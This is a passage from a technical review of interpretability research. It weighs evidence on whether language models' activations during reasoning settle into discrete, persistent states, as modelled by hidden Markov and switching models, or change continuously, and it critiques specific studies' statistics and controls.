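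The 0.73 is probably too high, because the fit and the evaluation apparently used the same traces. Each fit used all the available traces for its source, and each evaluation used all the available traces for its target. If the 40,000 transitions were spread evenly over eight models and eight benchmarks, each fit would have about 625 transitions, or 156 per state. A linear rule with 40 inputs would then reach an $R^2$ of about 0.26 on its own training data even if the outputs were pure noise.

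The scores for the same model on a new benchmark avoid this problem and are the study's best evidence that something general carries over. But a single linear rule might transfer just as well, so the scores do not show that the states are responsible. Carson and Reisizadeh say that the switching model often did better than a single rule when they moved it between model families, but they do not give the figures.

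Transfer between families is harder to interpret. The principal components of one model have no relation to those of another, so a rule about component 3 in Llama should not carry over to Mistral. A score of 0.4 is still possible without discrete states if activations in every model tend to drift smoothly back towards their average. If each coordinate keeps 65% of its distance from the average from one sentence to the next, the rule "multiply by 0.65" has an $R^2$ of 0.42 in any model and any set of coordinates.

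### Sudden changes of belief

Carson and Reisizadeh also studied a case in which abrupt switches seem natural. They gave Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT prompts on twelve themes of misinformation, such as false claims about vaccines. Some traces contained only neutral questions, while others had misleading prompts inserted at fixed points. This produced about 3,000 traces of roughly 50 sentences each, long enough for states to persist and return. After each sentence, a separate query measured how far the model accepted the false claim:

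$$\text{belief} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

Most scores were close to 0 or 1, and traces tended either to stay factual or to move sharply towards the false claim. A switching model with three states predicted the next activation with an $R^2$ of 0.72 for Llama-2-70B and 0.69 for Gemma-7B-IT. It also predicted whether a trace would end at the false claim, with 88% and 85% accuracy respectively.

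The most important comparison is with a gated recurrent unit network, a general-purpose neural network for sequences. It has no discrete states but can learn smooth, nonlinear dynamics, so it is a much stricter comparison than one linear rule. On Llama-2-70B it scored 0.48 according to the paper's table, or just under 0.6 according to the text. The switching model did clearly better than both figures. That would be good evidence for discrete states if both models had made their forecasts from the past alone. However, the gated recurrent network processes a sequence forwards, while the switching model's state probabilities may have depended on later sentences.

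The two peaks in the belief scores are weaker evidence for discrete states than they appear, because the scoring formula can produce them on its own. With $x = \ln\left[P(\text{True})/P(\text{False})\right]$, the score equals $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which flattens out at both ends. Suppose $x$ is spread evenly between −6 and 6, with no clusters. Only 23% of the scores would fall between 0.2 and 0.8, and the rest would pile up near 0 and 1. A steady move in $x$ from −6 to 6 would also look like a sudden change in belief. Plotting $x$ itself would show whether the jump is real.

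The switches also seem to come from outside the fitted model. When Carson and Reisizadeh simulated traces from it, they added a small displacement at the points where misleading prompts would appear. Without it, the rapid shifts in belief did not occur. The 88% accuracy may partly reflect the same cause, since the presence of misleading prompts might be enough to predict a trace's ending well. Carson and Reisizadeh do not report how accurate a prediction based only on that would be.

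### Base models and their reasoning versions

Harrasse and colleagues studied what changes when a model learns to reason. Their design is better because each reasoning model has its own base model as a control. DeepSeek made three of the reasoning models by distillation, training the base models Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on text from its much larger model R1. The fourth is QwQ-32B, whose base model is Qwen2.5-32B. The researchers tested all the models on GSM8K and SVAMP (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects).

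They fitted an autoregressive HMM to each model's CEBRA embeddings, chose the number of states by BIC and computed four measures.

The *effective number of states* discounts states that the model rarely uses. If $\rho_k$ is the share of sentences in state $k$, it is

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \rho_k \ln \rho_k\right).$$

Four equally common states give 4, while four states with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 2.6.

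*Persistence* is the share of sentences whose successor is in the same state, so it is an average self-transition probability. *Transition differentiation* measures how far the rows of the transition matrix are from uniform, where every state is equally likely to come next:

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\gamma_{jk} - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

The *spectral gap* is $1 - |\lambda_2|$, where $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. It describes how quickly the starting state's influence on later states fades. With a gap of 0.2, that influence shrinks by about 20% per sentence in the long run, and with a smaller gap it fades more slowly.

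| Pair (base → reasoning) | Effective states | Persistence | Transition differentiation | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Qwen 32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

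Average persistence clearly rises in only two of the four pairs, although the paper's title refers to persistent states. It is flat in the 1.5B pair and slightly lower in the 14B pair. For the three distilled pairs, these averages come from the last layer. Persistence still does not rise in the 14B pair (0.80 to 0.79) or the 1.5B pair (0.81 in both models) when the middle layers are included.

Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on transition differentiation, the measure that improves most consistently. But this measure adds almost no information beyond persistence and the number of states. If the self-transition is the only one with a probability above $1/K$, a row's distance from uniform is exactly $p - 1/K$, where $p$ is the self-transition probability. In all eight cases in the table, persistence minus $1/K_{\text{eff}}$ is within 0.02 of the reported value. For the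 14B pair, this calculation gives 0.45 and 0.60, compared with reported values of 0.43 and 0.58. Transition differentiation rises for this pair only because the reasoning model has more states.

The number of states BIC selects depends on the amount of data. Suppose an extra state raises the log-likelihood by 0.5 per sentence and adds 50 parameters. With 100 sentences, the fit term improves by 100 but the penalty grows by 230, so BIC selects the model without the extra state. With 1,000 sentences, the improvement is 1,000 and the penalty is 345, so BIC selects the model with it. Models trained to reason usually write longer traces, so BIC could select more states for them even if their activations followed the same dynamics as those of other models.

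The spectral gap falls in all four pairs, but this does not show that states recur. If a trace always passes through three stages in the same order, and the first has a self-transition probability of 0.8, the second has 0.9, and the third lasts until the end, the eigenvalues are 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The gap is then 0.1, about the same as in the reasoning models. Harrasse and colleagues describe their reasoning traces as often moving in stages from an initial region to a final one. In one example, the Llama reasoning model does return to earlier states before it finishes, but they do not count how often this happens.

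### Persistence with the same number of states

The evidence for persistence is much stronger when both models have the same number of states, because extra states no longer lower the reasoning model's persistence. With five states for every model, average persistence over the three distilled pairs and four benchmarks rises from 0.66 to 0.81. It rises in all 12 comparisons, including the four for the 14B pair.

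The difference also remained in the control with random sentence pairs, although it nearly disappeared for the 14B pair on MATH-500 (0.65 and 0.66). Removing the prior on the transition matrix barely changed the other three measures.

Another possible explanation is that correct solutions have longer-lasting states and reasoning models simply solve more problems. To rule this out, Harrasse and colleagues repeated the analysis on GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved. On the 1,116 such problems for the 14B pair, the average visit to a state lasted 2.86 sentences in the base model and 8.65 in the reasoning model. On the 1,065 problems for the 1.5B pair, the averages were 2.18 and 4.73. The average self-transition probability was also higher in the reasoning models, at 0.90 compared with 0.71 in the 14B pair and 0.69 compared with 0.56 in the 1.5B pair. Both models used all five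 states about equally, so this comparison supports the claim that reasoning models stay in each state longer, but not that they use more states.

None of the controls matches the traces for length, which is the most serious gap in the case for persistence. Even when the probability of switching is the same, visits are shorter on average in short traces because the end of the trace cuts them off. For a trace of $T$ sentences with self-transition probability $p$, the expected number of visits is $1 + (T-1)(1-p)$. If $p = 0.9$, the trace length divided by the expected number of visits is 4.0 sentences for a trace of six sentences and 8.7 for a trace of 60.

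Wordiness affects the self-transition probability, although this cutoff does not. Suppose two models solve a problem in the same four stages, but one writes two sentences per stage and the other writes six. The first stays in the same state in 4 of its 7 transitions (57%) and the second in 20 of 23 (87%). That difference is larger than most in the study, even though both models spend a quarter of their trace in each stage. To separate the two explanations, one could measure each visit to a state as a share of its trace, or compare only traces of similar length.

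### Shuffled sentences and the gain from switching

When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences, the average visit to a state on GSM8K fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04 in the 14B reasoning model, and from 3.20 to 1.96 in its base model. The difference between reasoning and base models was larger in the true order than in the shuffled order for all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The order of the sentences therefore matters, but shuffling destroys a smooth drift as thoroughly as it does discrete states. A null model for discrete states would need to preserve the drift and remove only the jumps.

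The same experiment measured how much the switching model improved $R^2$ over a single linear rule. In the true order, $R^2$ always improved, which supports the idea that one rule is not enough. But the gain was smaller for the reasoning model than for its base model in all six reported comparisons, which cover the three distilled pairs on GSM8K and MATH-500. The gain averaged 0.080 for the base models and 0.048 for the reasoning models. For Llama on MATH-500, it was 0.116 before reasoning training and 0.042 after.

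If training a model to reason made its states more distinct, switching should help more, not less. In another experiment, on GSM8K and SVAMP, switching models explained less of the variation in the reasoning models than in the base models, with an average $R^2$ of 0.38 compared with 0.55. This counts against the explanation that switching helps reasoning models less because a single rule already predicts them well and leaves little room for improvement.

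That experiment also tested whether each model's rules could predict the other model's activations. On the reasoning model, the base model's rules achieved an $R^2$ 25% lower than the reasoning model's own rules did. On the base model, the reasoning model's rules had a 17% loss. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that reasoning training reorganises dynamics that the base model already has. The asymmetry is consistent with that, but it would also be expected if reasoning traces contained everything found in ordinary solutions plus other kinds of text, such as doubts and second attempts.

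These forecasts have the same problem as those of Carson and Reisizadeh, because the states come from forward and backward passes over the entire trace, including later steps. The shuffled traces offer some reassurance that using later steps does not guarantee a positive gain, since the gain there was negative in every case, as low as −0.437. But a switching model can always use the single rule in every state, so it should do about as well at worst. A gain far below zero therefore points to overfitting or a failed fit, which makes the shuffled results a poor guide to how much of the gain in the true order is real.

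### States and stages of reasoning

If the states are general modes of reasoning, the same ones should appear on different benchmarks. Harrasse and colleagues trained one CEBRA encoder on GSM8K, applied it to SVAMP, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, and fitted four states to each benchmark. The transition matrices from GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro had a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. The matrix from MATH-500 matched less well.

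That score is easier to reach than it sounds. Take two four-state chains that choose evenly among the other states when they switch, with self-transition probabilities of 0.80 and 0.65. Visits to a state last 5 sentences on average in the first chain and about 3 in the second, yet the chains' similarity is 0.88. The state centres also matched well, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.76, but only after a rotation chosen to align them. All the benchmarks shared one encoder, so their embeddings were already in the same space, and comparing them without rotation would have been a stronger test. Rules fitted on one of these three benchmarks still predicted the others better than a single linear rule did, which is more convincing evidence.

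To find out what the states mean, Harrasse and colleagues had a separate language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, label each GSM8K sentence with a stage they had defined, such as setting up the problem, active computation, self-checking or giving the final answer. In the 1.5B model, a single state contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. The 14B model had separate states for uncertainty and checking. All three models had a state that contained most of the final answers, while planning and problem setup were spread over several states.

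This is the most intuitive evidence for discrete modes, because the HMM was fitted without information about the stages. However, the percentages need to be compared with each state's share of all sentences. If a state covers 60% of all sentences and contains 78% of the uncertain ones, it is only weakly specialised. Final answers are also easy to isolate because they come at the end and have a standard form. The labels come from the text, so a state that only responded to phrases like "wait" or "let me check" would match them just as well.

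A similar study also failed to find the match. In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, Gupta and Kumar fitted switching models to a distilled Llama model of the same kind on 997 mathematics traces. The states had almost no overlap with reasoning phases and instead followed position and token type.

### Reinforcement learning as an explanation

Harrasse and colleagues suggest that learning to reason makes states last longer because of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the ones that reach a correct answer. Ordinary pretraining rewards the model for each next token separately, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the whole trace. They argue that this favours coherent strategies that continue over many steps, and therefore favours staying in one mode.

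Their formal version treats each state as an option that the model can follow. Let $V_i(x)$ be the expected reward for following option $i$ in situation $x$, and suppose the model chooses among $K$ options with probabilities proportional to $e^{V_i(x)/\beta}$. A small $\beta$ makes it pick the best option more reliably. If the current option is better than every alternative by at least $m$ in a share $1-\delta$ of situations, then its average self-transition probability satisfies

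$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma_{ii}] \ge \frac{1-\delta}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-m/\beta}}.$$

With five options, $m/\beta = 3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the model stays with its current option at least 75% of the time.

The formula is correct, but persistence follows directly from the assumption that continuing is usually worth more than switching. The argument doesn't show that rewarding correct answers creates this advantage. Such a reward could just as well favour a model that stops calculating at the right moment and checks its work. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, reach nearly the opposite result in a theoretical model where reasoning moves within clusters and only rarely between them. There, a standard form of reinforcement learning can train the model to favour the rare steps between clusters, which would shorten its stays within each cluster.

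The explanation also does not apply directly to most of the models in the study. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek made its distilled models by supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples from R1, without reinforcement learning. They learned to imitate text token by token, which supposedly does not reward persistence. Reinforcement learning shaped R1, and the distilled models may have inherited its effects, but only through the text R1 wrote. If persistence can pass between models this way, it may be a property of the writing style.

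QwQ-32B is the exception, since Qwen's *QwQ-32B* model card lists both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Persistence rises by 0.05 in that pair, compared with 0.12 in the distilled Llama model. Reinforcement learning is therefore not necessary for the effect, but it is unclear from this pair whether it contributes, because QwQ-32B differs from its base model in both kinds of training.

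Harrasse and colleagues also examined the states at several points while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 traces from R1. The effective number of states rose early, from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500, and the spectral gap fell to its lowest value around the middle of training. But persistence decreased. They suggest that raising it might require longer training or updating all the weights, since they had trained only a small set of added ones. The growing number of states could also account for some of the decrease. Because this was again supervised training, it could not test their explanation.

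A direct test would need a model whose only training after pretraining was reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base without first showing it examples of reasoning. Comparing R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base on traces of similar length, with the same number of states, would show whether rewards for whole traces make states last longer. This would be expensive because both models have 671 billion parameters, but researchers could make the same comparison with any smaller base model they train in this way.

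## The case that the internal state changes continuously

The opposing view is that a model's activations change continuously and never settle into one of a few modes. They carry many pieces of information at once, most of which vary by degree, such as how likely a line of reasoning is to succeed. On this view, fitting an HMM to activations is like sorting a year's temperatures into cold, mild and hot. The labels can be useful, and cold spells do last and return, but the analyst chooses the borders. People who hold this view can therefore accept that states persist and recur, but they deny that the states are separated, which is the third requirement for an operating regime.

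### Beliefs about a hidden process

Suppose a model's training text comes from a process with a few discrete states. The model may not develop matching discrete states, because it receives only tokens, and a single token rarely identifies the state for certain. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each state and updates all of them after every token. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief. It is the quantity $f_t(k)$ that the forward pass of an HMM computes, and it varies continuously even though the process jumps between discrete states.

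Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in a small transformer. Its training data came from a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. The process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state produces its own favourite token 85% of the time and each of the other two 7.5% of the time. An observer who starts with no information, reads AABB and updates the belief with the forward pass goes through these values:

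| Tokens so far | State 1 (favours A) | State 2 (favours B) | State 3 (favours C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AAB | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 |
| AABB | 0.097 | 0.887 | 0.016 |

State 1 is the most probable state after both AA and AAB, so a segmentation would give both positions the same label. But the best estimate of the probability that the next token is A drops from 76% after AA to 47% after AAB. A model that kept only the label would predict the next token badly.

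We can draw every possible belief as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each of the three possible tokens maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so there are three copies after one token, nine after two and 59,049 after ten. The reachable points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues trained the transformer, which had four layers and activations of 64 numbers, only to predict the next token. They fitted a linear regression from the last layer's activations to the three probabilities, and its output reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

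They also tried a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ. This process has five states, and an observer can hold only 36 distinct beliefs about which state it is in. The activations should therefore form separate clusters, but far more than five. No single layer represented all the beliefs, but the layers together did. Segmenting one layer, as is usual for reasoning traces, would miss such a structure.

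### From artificial sequences to real text

The hidden process behind ordinary text is unknown, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. While Gemma-2-2B wrote text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions at every token. The direction followed a Markov chain arranged in a ring, with a self-transition probability of 0.95, so each direction lasted 20 tokens on average before changing. Jerpelea then trained a second, smaller transformer on the text alone.

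A linear regression on the small transformer's activations recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The regression picked the correct state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer, which had access to Gemma's exact token probabilities. But another small transformer, trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven states, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the recoverable belief came from recognising which direction had influenced the recent text, and only a little from having learned the order of the states.

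Evidence from a full-sized model is more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes 13 groups of features in Gemma-2-9B that might encode beliefs. The paper tested whether a position inside the possible triangle (or its equivalent for more states) was more predictive than any single feature. This held near the corners in three groups and in the interior in four, and the paper presents these results as preliminary.

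Being able to read a belief from a network's activations also does not prove that the network updates that belief from token to token. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 pretrained models sequences from 75 HMMs. The models' predictions approached the best possible ones as the sequences grew longer, but no single known algorithm matched their predictions in every setting. In a one-layer transformer trained on a single three-state HMM, attention fell mostly on a few recent tokens. A linear rule applied to the last eight tokens almost exactly reproduced how that transformer turned activations into predictions. This weakens the claim that networks update a belief more than the claim that their internal state changes continuously, because a weighted sum over recent tokens is also graded.

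### When beliefs look discrete

Defenders of discrete states can reply that a belief may still spend nearly all its time close to a corner. Suppose each state of Mess3 produced its most likely token 99% of the time instead of 85%. After a long run of As, a single B would raise the probability of state 2 from almost zero to 91%. The belief would still be continuous in principle, but it would jump from corner to corner, and replacing it with a label would lose very little information.

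A reasoning trace could plausibly provide strong evidence of the model's current state. If a model spends ten sentences checking its work, an observer has perhaps 200 tokens from which to identify that activity. Jerpelea similarly argues that, with the planted states, the belief approaches certainty after enough tokens in one state. But even with visits of 20 tokens, an ideal observer's accuracy was only 0.76, which is also the average probability it gave to its most probable state.

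How close beliefs come to the corners therefore depends on the process, so researchers have to measure it for reasoning traces. The argument also concerns uncertainty about a process outside the network, whereas a model writes its own reasoning trace. Its activations might represent uncertainty about whether its answer is right but not about whether it is calculating or checking.

### Recurrent networks that imitate an HMM

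A network can also produce discrete-looking behaviour without one stable activity pattern per state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, whose units' activity feeds back into them at the next step, to generate sequences with the same statistics as those from an HMM. The networks received random noise at every step. The ones they analysed most closely had 150 units each.

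Torre and colleagues found that such a network had a single resting point, whereas the two-well picture of metastability suggests one for each latent state. The activity always returned to this point when they removed the noise. With the noise on, the activity circled along a closed loop. It lingered in slow regions, where the most probable output typically stayed the same for more than eight steps, then crossed quickly to the next. In the network trained on a two-state HMM, two groups of three units started these crossings. Silencing a group trapped the activity in its current region.

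The number of slow regions did not always match the number of latent states. For HMMs whose states formed a line, with outputs changing gradually along it, going from two states to five added no slow regions. The network produced the intermediate output probabilities by changing how it read the same loop. Counting the states in the outputs would therefore have given the wrong number of regions. However, these HMMs favour that result, because Torre and colleagues designed the extra states as finer divisions of one continuous range.

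The study supports both views. Its equations are continuous and have only one resting point, but the slow regions persist, recur and have fast crossings between them, so they meet the definition of metastable states. A system governed by continuous equations can therefore still have operating regimes. The study gives little insight into how a transformer might produce them, because a plain transformer has neither the loop within a layer nor fresh noise at every unit.

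### Many features with their own timescales

Another objection is that one label could not describe all of a network's activity, even if every part of it switched cleanly on and off. A trace can be about geometry, in English, in the middle of a calculation and close to an answer, and each of these can change without the others. Ten independent on-off features have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ joint states, and an ordinary HMM with that many states has over a million free transition probabilities.

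The joint state also changes much faster than its parts. If each of the ten features keeps its value from one token to the next with probability 0.95, each value lasts 20 tokens on average. All ten stay the same with probability $0.95^{10} = 0.60$, so the joint state lasts only 2.5 tokens on average. An HMM with five states could not represent most of the features, and its states would probably track whichever ones contribute most to the variance.

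Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and measured how long individual features last. After a feature became active, later activations stayed shifted in its direction, and the shift faded at very different rates for different features. The shift faded faster in sequences stitched together from unrelated sentences, so part of the persistence depended on the document staying on one subject.

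They then built an autoencoder that learns a timescale for each feature. Feature $j$ has a running value $r_j$, which at every token moves a fraction $1-\lambda_j$ of the way towards the feature's new activity $a_j$:

$$r_j \leftarrow r_j + (1-\lambda_j)(a_j - r_j)$$

The autoencoder rebuilds the activation from these running values. A feature with $\lambda_j = 0.5$ loses half its value in one token, while one with $\lambda_j = 0.99$ takes 69 tokens to do so. The dictionary had 16,384 features, of which about 20 became active at each token. Most of the learned timescales were short and a few were long, with a continuous range between them.

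The slow features carried information about the wider context. When Luo and colleagues joined passages on different academic subjects, a classifier using only the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as one using features they had chosen using the subject labels. Slow features were also more likely to become active at punctuation and conjunctions. Sampling a reasoning trace at the ends of sentences may therefore favour slow features and make the activations look more persistent than they are at other tokens.

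This is good evidence for separate timescales but not for smooth change within each feature. The measured fading is an average over many occasions. If a feature's signal ended abruptly each time, with a 1% chance of ending at each token, the average would still fall smoothly, by 1% per token. Averaging made steps look like ramps in recordings from parietal cortex in the same way. The autoencoder also imposes gradual change on the running value it learns, just as an HMM imposes jumps on its data. When a feature with $\lambda_j = 0.99$ switches fully on, its running value reaches only 10% of the new level after ten tokens and 63% after 100.

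### Factorial HMMs as an answer

A factorial HMM keeps discrete states but gives up the single label. It runs several Markov chains side by side, each with its own state and its own transition matrix, and the observation depends on all of them. With $M$ chains, where $z_t^{(m)}$ is the state of chain $m$,

$$P(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} P\!\left(z_t^{(m)} \mid z_{t-1}^{(m)}\right), \qquad y_t = d + \sum_{m=1}^{M} w^{(m)}_{z_t^{(m)}} + \varepsilon_t.$$

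Here $w^{(m)}_k$ is the vector that chain $m$ contributes when it is in state $k$, $d$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Ten chains with two states each can describe all 1,024 combinations with 20 transition probabilities. One chain's state could represent the subject of the text over hundreds of tokens, while another's could represent whether the model is calculating or checking. The sum also suits a residual stream because each layer adds its output to the stream.

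Such a model is harder to fit because each observation depends on all the chains, even though they move independently. An exact forward pass therefore has to keep a probability for every combination of their states. This is easy for 1,024 combinations but impractical for the more than one billion that 30 two-state chains produce, so researchers would need approximations. They would also have to choose both the number of chains and the number of states in each.

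Some evidence suggests that transformers separate independent factors. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes. Tracking all the combinations jointly would require 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately would require only 10. When the processes were independent, about 10 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations, whereas a joint representation would need 135. Early in training, the transformers favoured separate factors even when the processes were not fully independent and separating them made predictions worse.

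These processes were artificial, and most of the sequences were only eight tokens long. The activations also encoded a continuous belief within each factor, so the result supports using several variables instead of one but doesn't show that each variable is discrete. If several variables are needed, a network-wide operating regime is a less natural idea. A more accurate question is whether a particular part of the activity, such as the part that distinguishes checking from calculating, has its own regimes.

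### Reasoning as movement along a path

Some researchers describe a reasoning trace as a path through activation space and examine its position, length and direction. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. They prompted the models to begin each part of a solution with "Step" and a number, then trained linear classifiers to identify the step number from the activation just before each marker.

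For the first step, accuracy was above 99% in every layer of all three versions. Later steps became easier to identify in deeper layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that each step occupies its own region, but the activations could still move smoothly between regions. The study sampled them only at the step markers, so even a smooth path would look like a series of clusters, just as five photographs of a car on a long road would show five well-separated positions.

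The prompt also imposed the steps, so the classifiers might have been detecting only the format. To check this, Sun and colleagues let the model answer freely and took activations at natural breaks, such as the ends of paragraphs. The best accuracies for the first five steps were between 83% and 93%, compared with 59% for classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contain information about progress that doesn't depend on the word "Step". If this information changes steadily through a trace, the average activation in an HMM state would drift too, which would violate stationarity. An HMM could also divide the trace by position, as the switching models in Gupta and Kumar's study appeared to do.

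Sun and colleagues also found that correct and incorrect solutions moved about the same distance between the first two steps (170.1 and 169.8 units), but correct ones moved further between the last step and the answer (115.0 versus 101.6). Features of the late path predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC of up to 0.87. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Predicting from the number of steps alone gave 0.65. The late-path predictor did worse on other tasks, with 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on the multi-subject benchmark MMLU.

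Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, used longer traces from three reasoning models, on science questions, competition mathematics and route-planning problems. They cut each trace into segments of 500 tokens, averaged the activations in each, and computed three measures:

- Net change is the distance from the first segment to the last, divided by the number of segments.
- Cumulative change is the total distance travelled between successive segments.
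- Aligned change is how closely each movement points in the overall direction from start to finish.

Correct traces tended to have more net change, less cumulative change and better alignment. Each measure predicted correctness with an average AUC between 0.71 and 0.74. The segments were imposed only to smooth the path and were not presented as phases of reasoning.

But all three measures depend on the length of the trace. Cumulative change grows as segments are added, net change is divided by the number of segments, and alignment falls with length. In a random walk in many dimensions, the average alignment between one movement and the overall direction is about $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ movements, or 0.5 for four and 0.25 for 16. If incorrect traces are longer, they will look less direct even when the model's internal state moves in the same way throughout.

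In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) compared six reasoning models with matched ordinary models on 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and logic. Their main measure was directness, the straight-line distance between the start and end of the internal state's path, divided by the path's length. On programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning models was −0.73. Removing the effect of trace length changed this to +0.41, so harder problems went with more direct paths than trace length would predict. In the ordinary models, the corrected correlation was −0.04.

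The difference between the two kinds of model was much smaller in mathematics (+0.05 and −0.11) and almost absent in logic (+0.26 and +0.24). Gjølbye and colleagues did not divide the traces into phases, so their result does not depend on an imposed segmentation. But it does not rule out discrete states either. A model that jumped among four fixed patterns would also trace a path with a measurable directness, and harder problems could change the order of its jumps. A path measure would favour continuity only if it predicted something that the sequence of states could not.

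Predictions of correctness have another weakness, because a classifier can do well just by detecting which questions are harder. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 traces per question from four models and trained a classifier to predict correctness from activations about 15% of the way through each trace. On a logical deduction task, its average AUC was 0.72 when comparing traces from different questions, but only 0.52, barely better than guessing, when comparing traces for the same question. On GSM8K it fell from 0.68 to 0.55. Much of the early signal therefore reflects the question rather than the model's path through it.

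A classifier trained on pairs of traces for the same question did better late in the trace, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.91 on GSM8K. So the path carries some information about its quality, at least near the end. He and colleagues divide their traces into phases by relative position, and set the number of phases to the most common number of steps in the training traces. Grouping activations by phase matched the clusters in the data better than grouping them by step number, with an agreement score of 0.53 instead of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the higher score came from traces of a single question at a time and the lower one from a mixture of questions, which could account for some of the improvement. Because phases are assigned by position, this method cannot detect a model returning to an earlier phase.

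## Whether the states are stationary and well separated

An HMM assumes that each latent state produces the same distribution of observations whenever it occurs, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the next state depends only on the present one. When one of these assumptions fails, the failure is rarely obvious, because extra states usually compensate for it. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with simulations based on animal movement. The simulations added one complication at a time to a two-state process, such as outliers, change over time, differences between individuals, or state durations that are not geometrically distributed. AIC and BIC tended to select too many states, because the extra states absorbed the structure the model had left out. Reasoning traces plausibly have all of these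 complications, so the selected number of states means little until someone has checked each assumption.

### Activations change with position

Stationarity means that each latent state's statistics and the transition probabilities stay the same throughout a trace. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured how activations change along ordinary text in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

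They first estimated how many dimensions the activations occupy at each position. They took the activations at position $t$ in many different texts, scaled them to length 1, and computed

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i(t)^2},$$

where $\lambda_i(t)$ is the share of the activations' total energy along the $i$-th principal direction. If the energy is spread equally over $k$ directions, then $d = k$. This number rose steadily with position. After they shuffled the activations within each text, it stayed nearly flat.

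They then compared each activation with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary process, the average similarity depends only on the gap between the two tokens. In both models, it also depended on the tokens' position in the text.

A third measurement was the share of an activation's variance that lies in the space spanned by the activations before it. With a context of 500 tokens, this share was up to 80%. Five hundred random directions would capture only about 12% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, and about 22% in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304. Persistent states would also make activations resemble earlier ones, so the result is not evidence against stationarity. The calculation uses the current activation to find the best combination of the earlier ones, so it also doesn't measure how well the earlier activations predict the current one.

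The growing dimension and the position-dependent similarity are signs of non-stationarity, but an HMM with fixed parameters could produce some of both. If every text starts in the same state, the statistics change with position until the influence of that state fades. With a spectral gap of 0.1, typical of the reasoning models that Harrasse and colleagues studied, about a tenth of this influence remains after 22 sentences, or 440 tokens at 20 tokens per sentence. Growth in dimension well beyond this point would need another explanation.

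A more direct test is to compare a fitted state's average activation in the first third of each held-out trace with its average in the last third, and to express the difference as a fraction of the distance to the nearest other state. If the average has moved half of that distance, the state's label no longer refers to one pattern. The classifiers that recovered progress through a solution from Llama's activations give some reason to expect such movement.

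### Segmenting only the slow part

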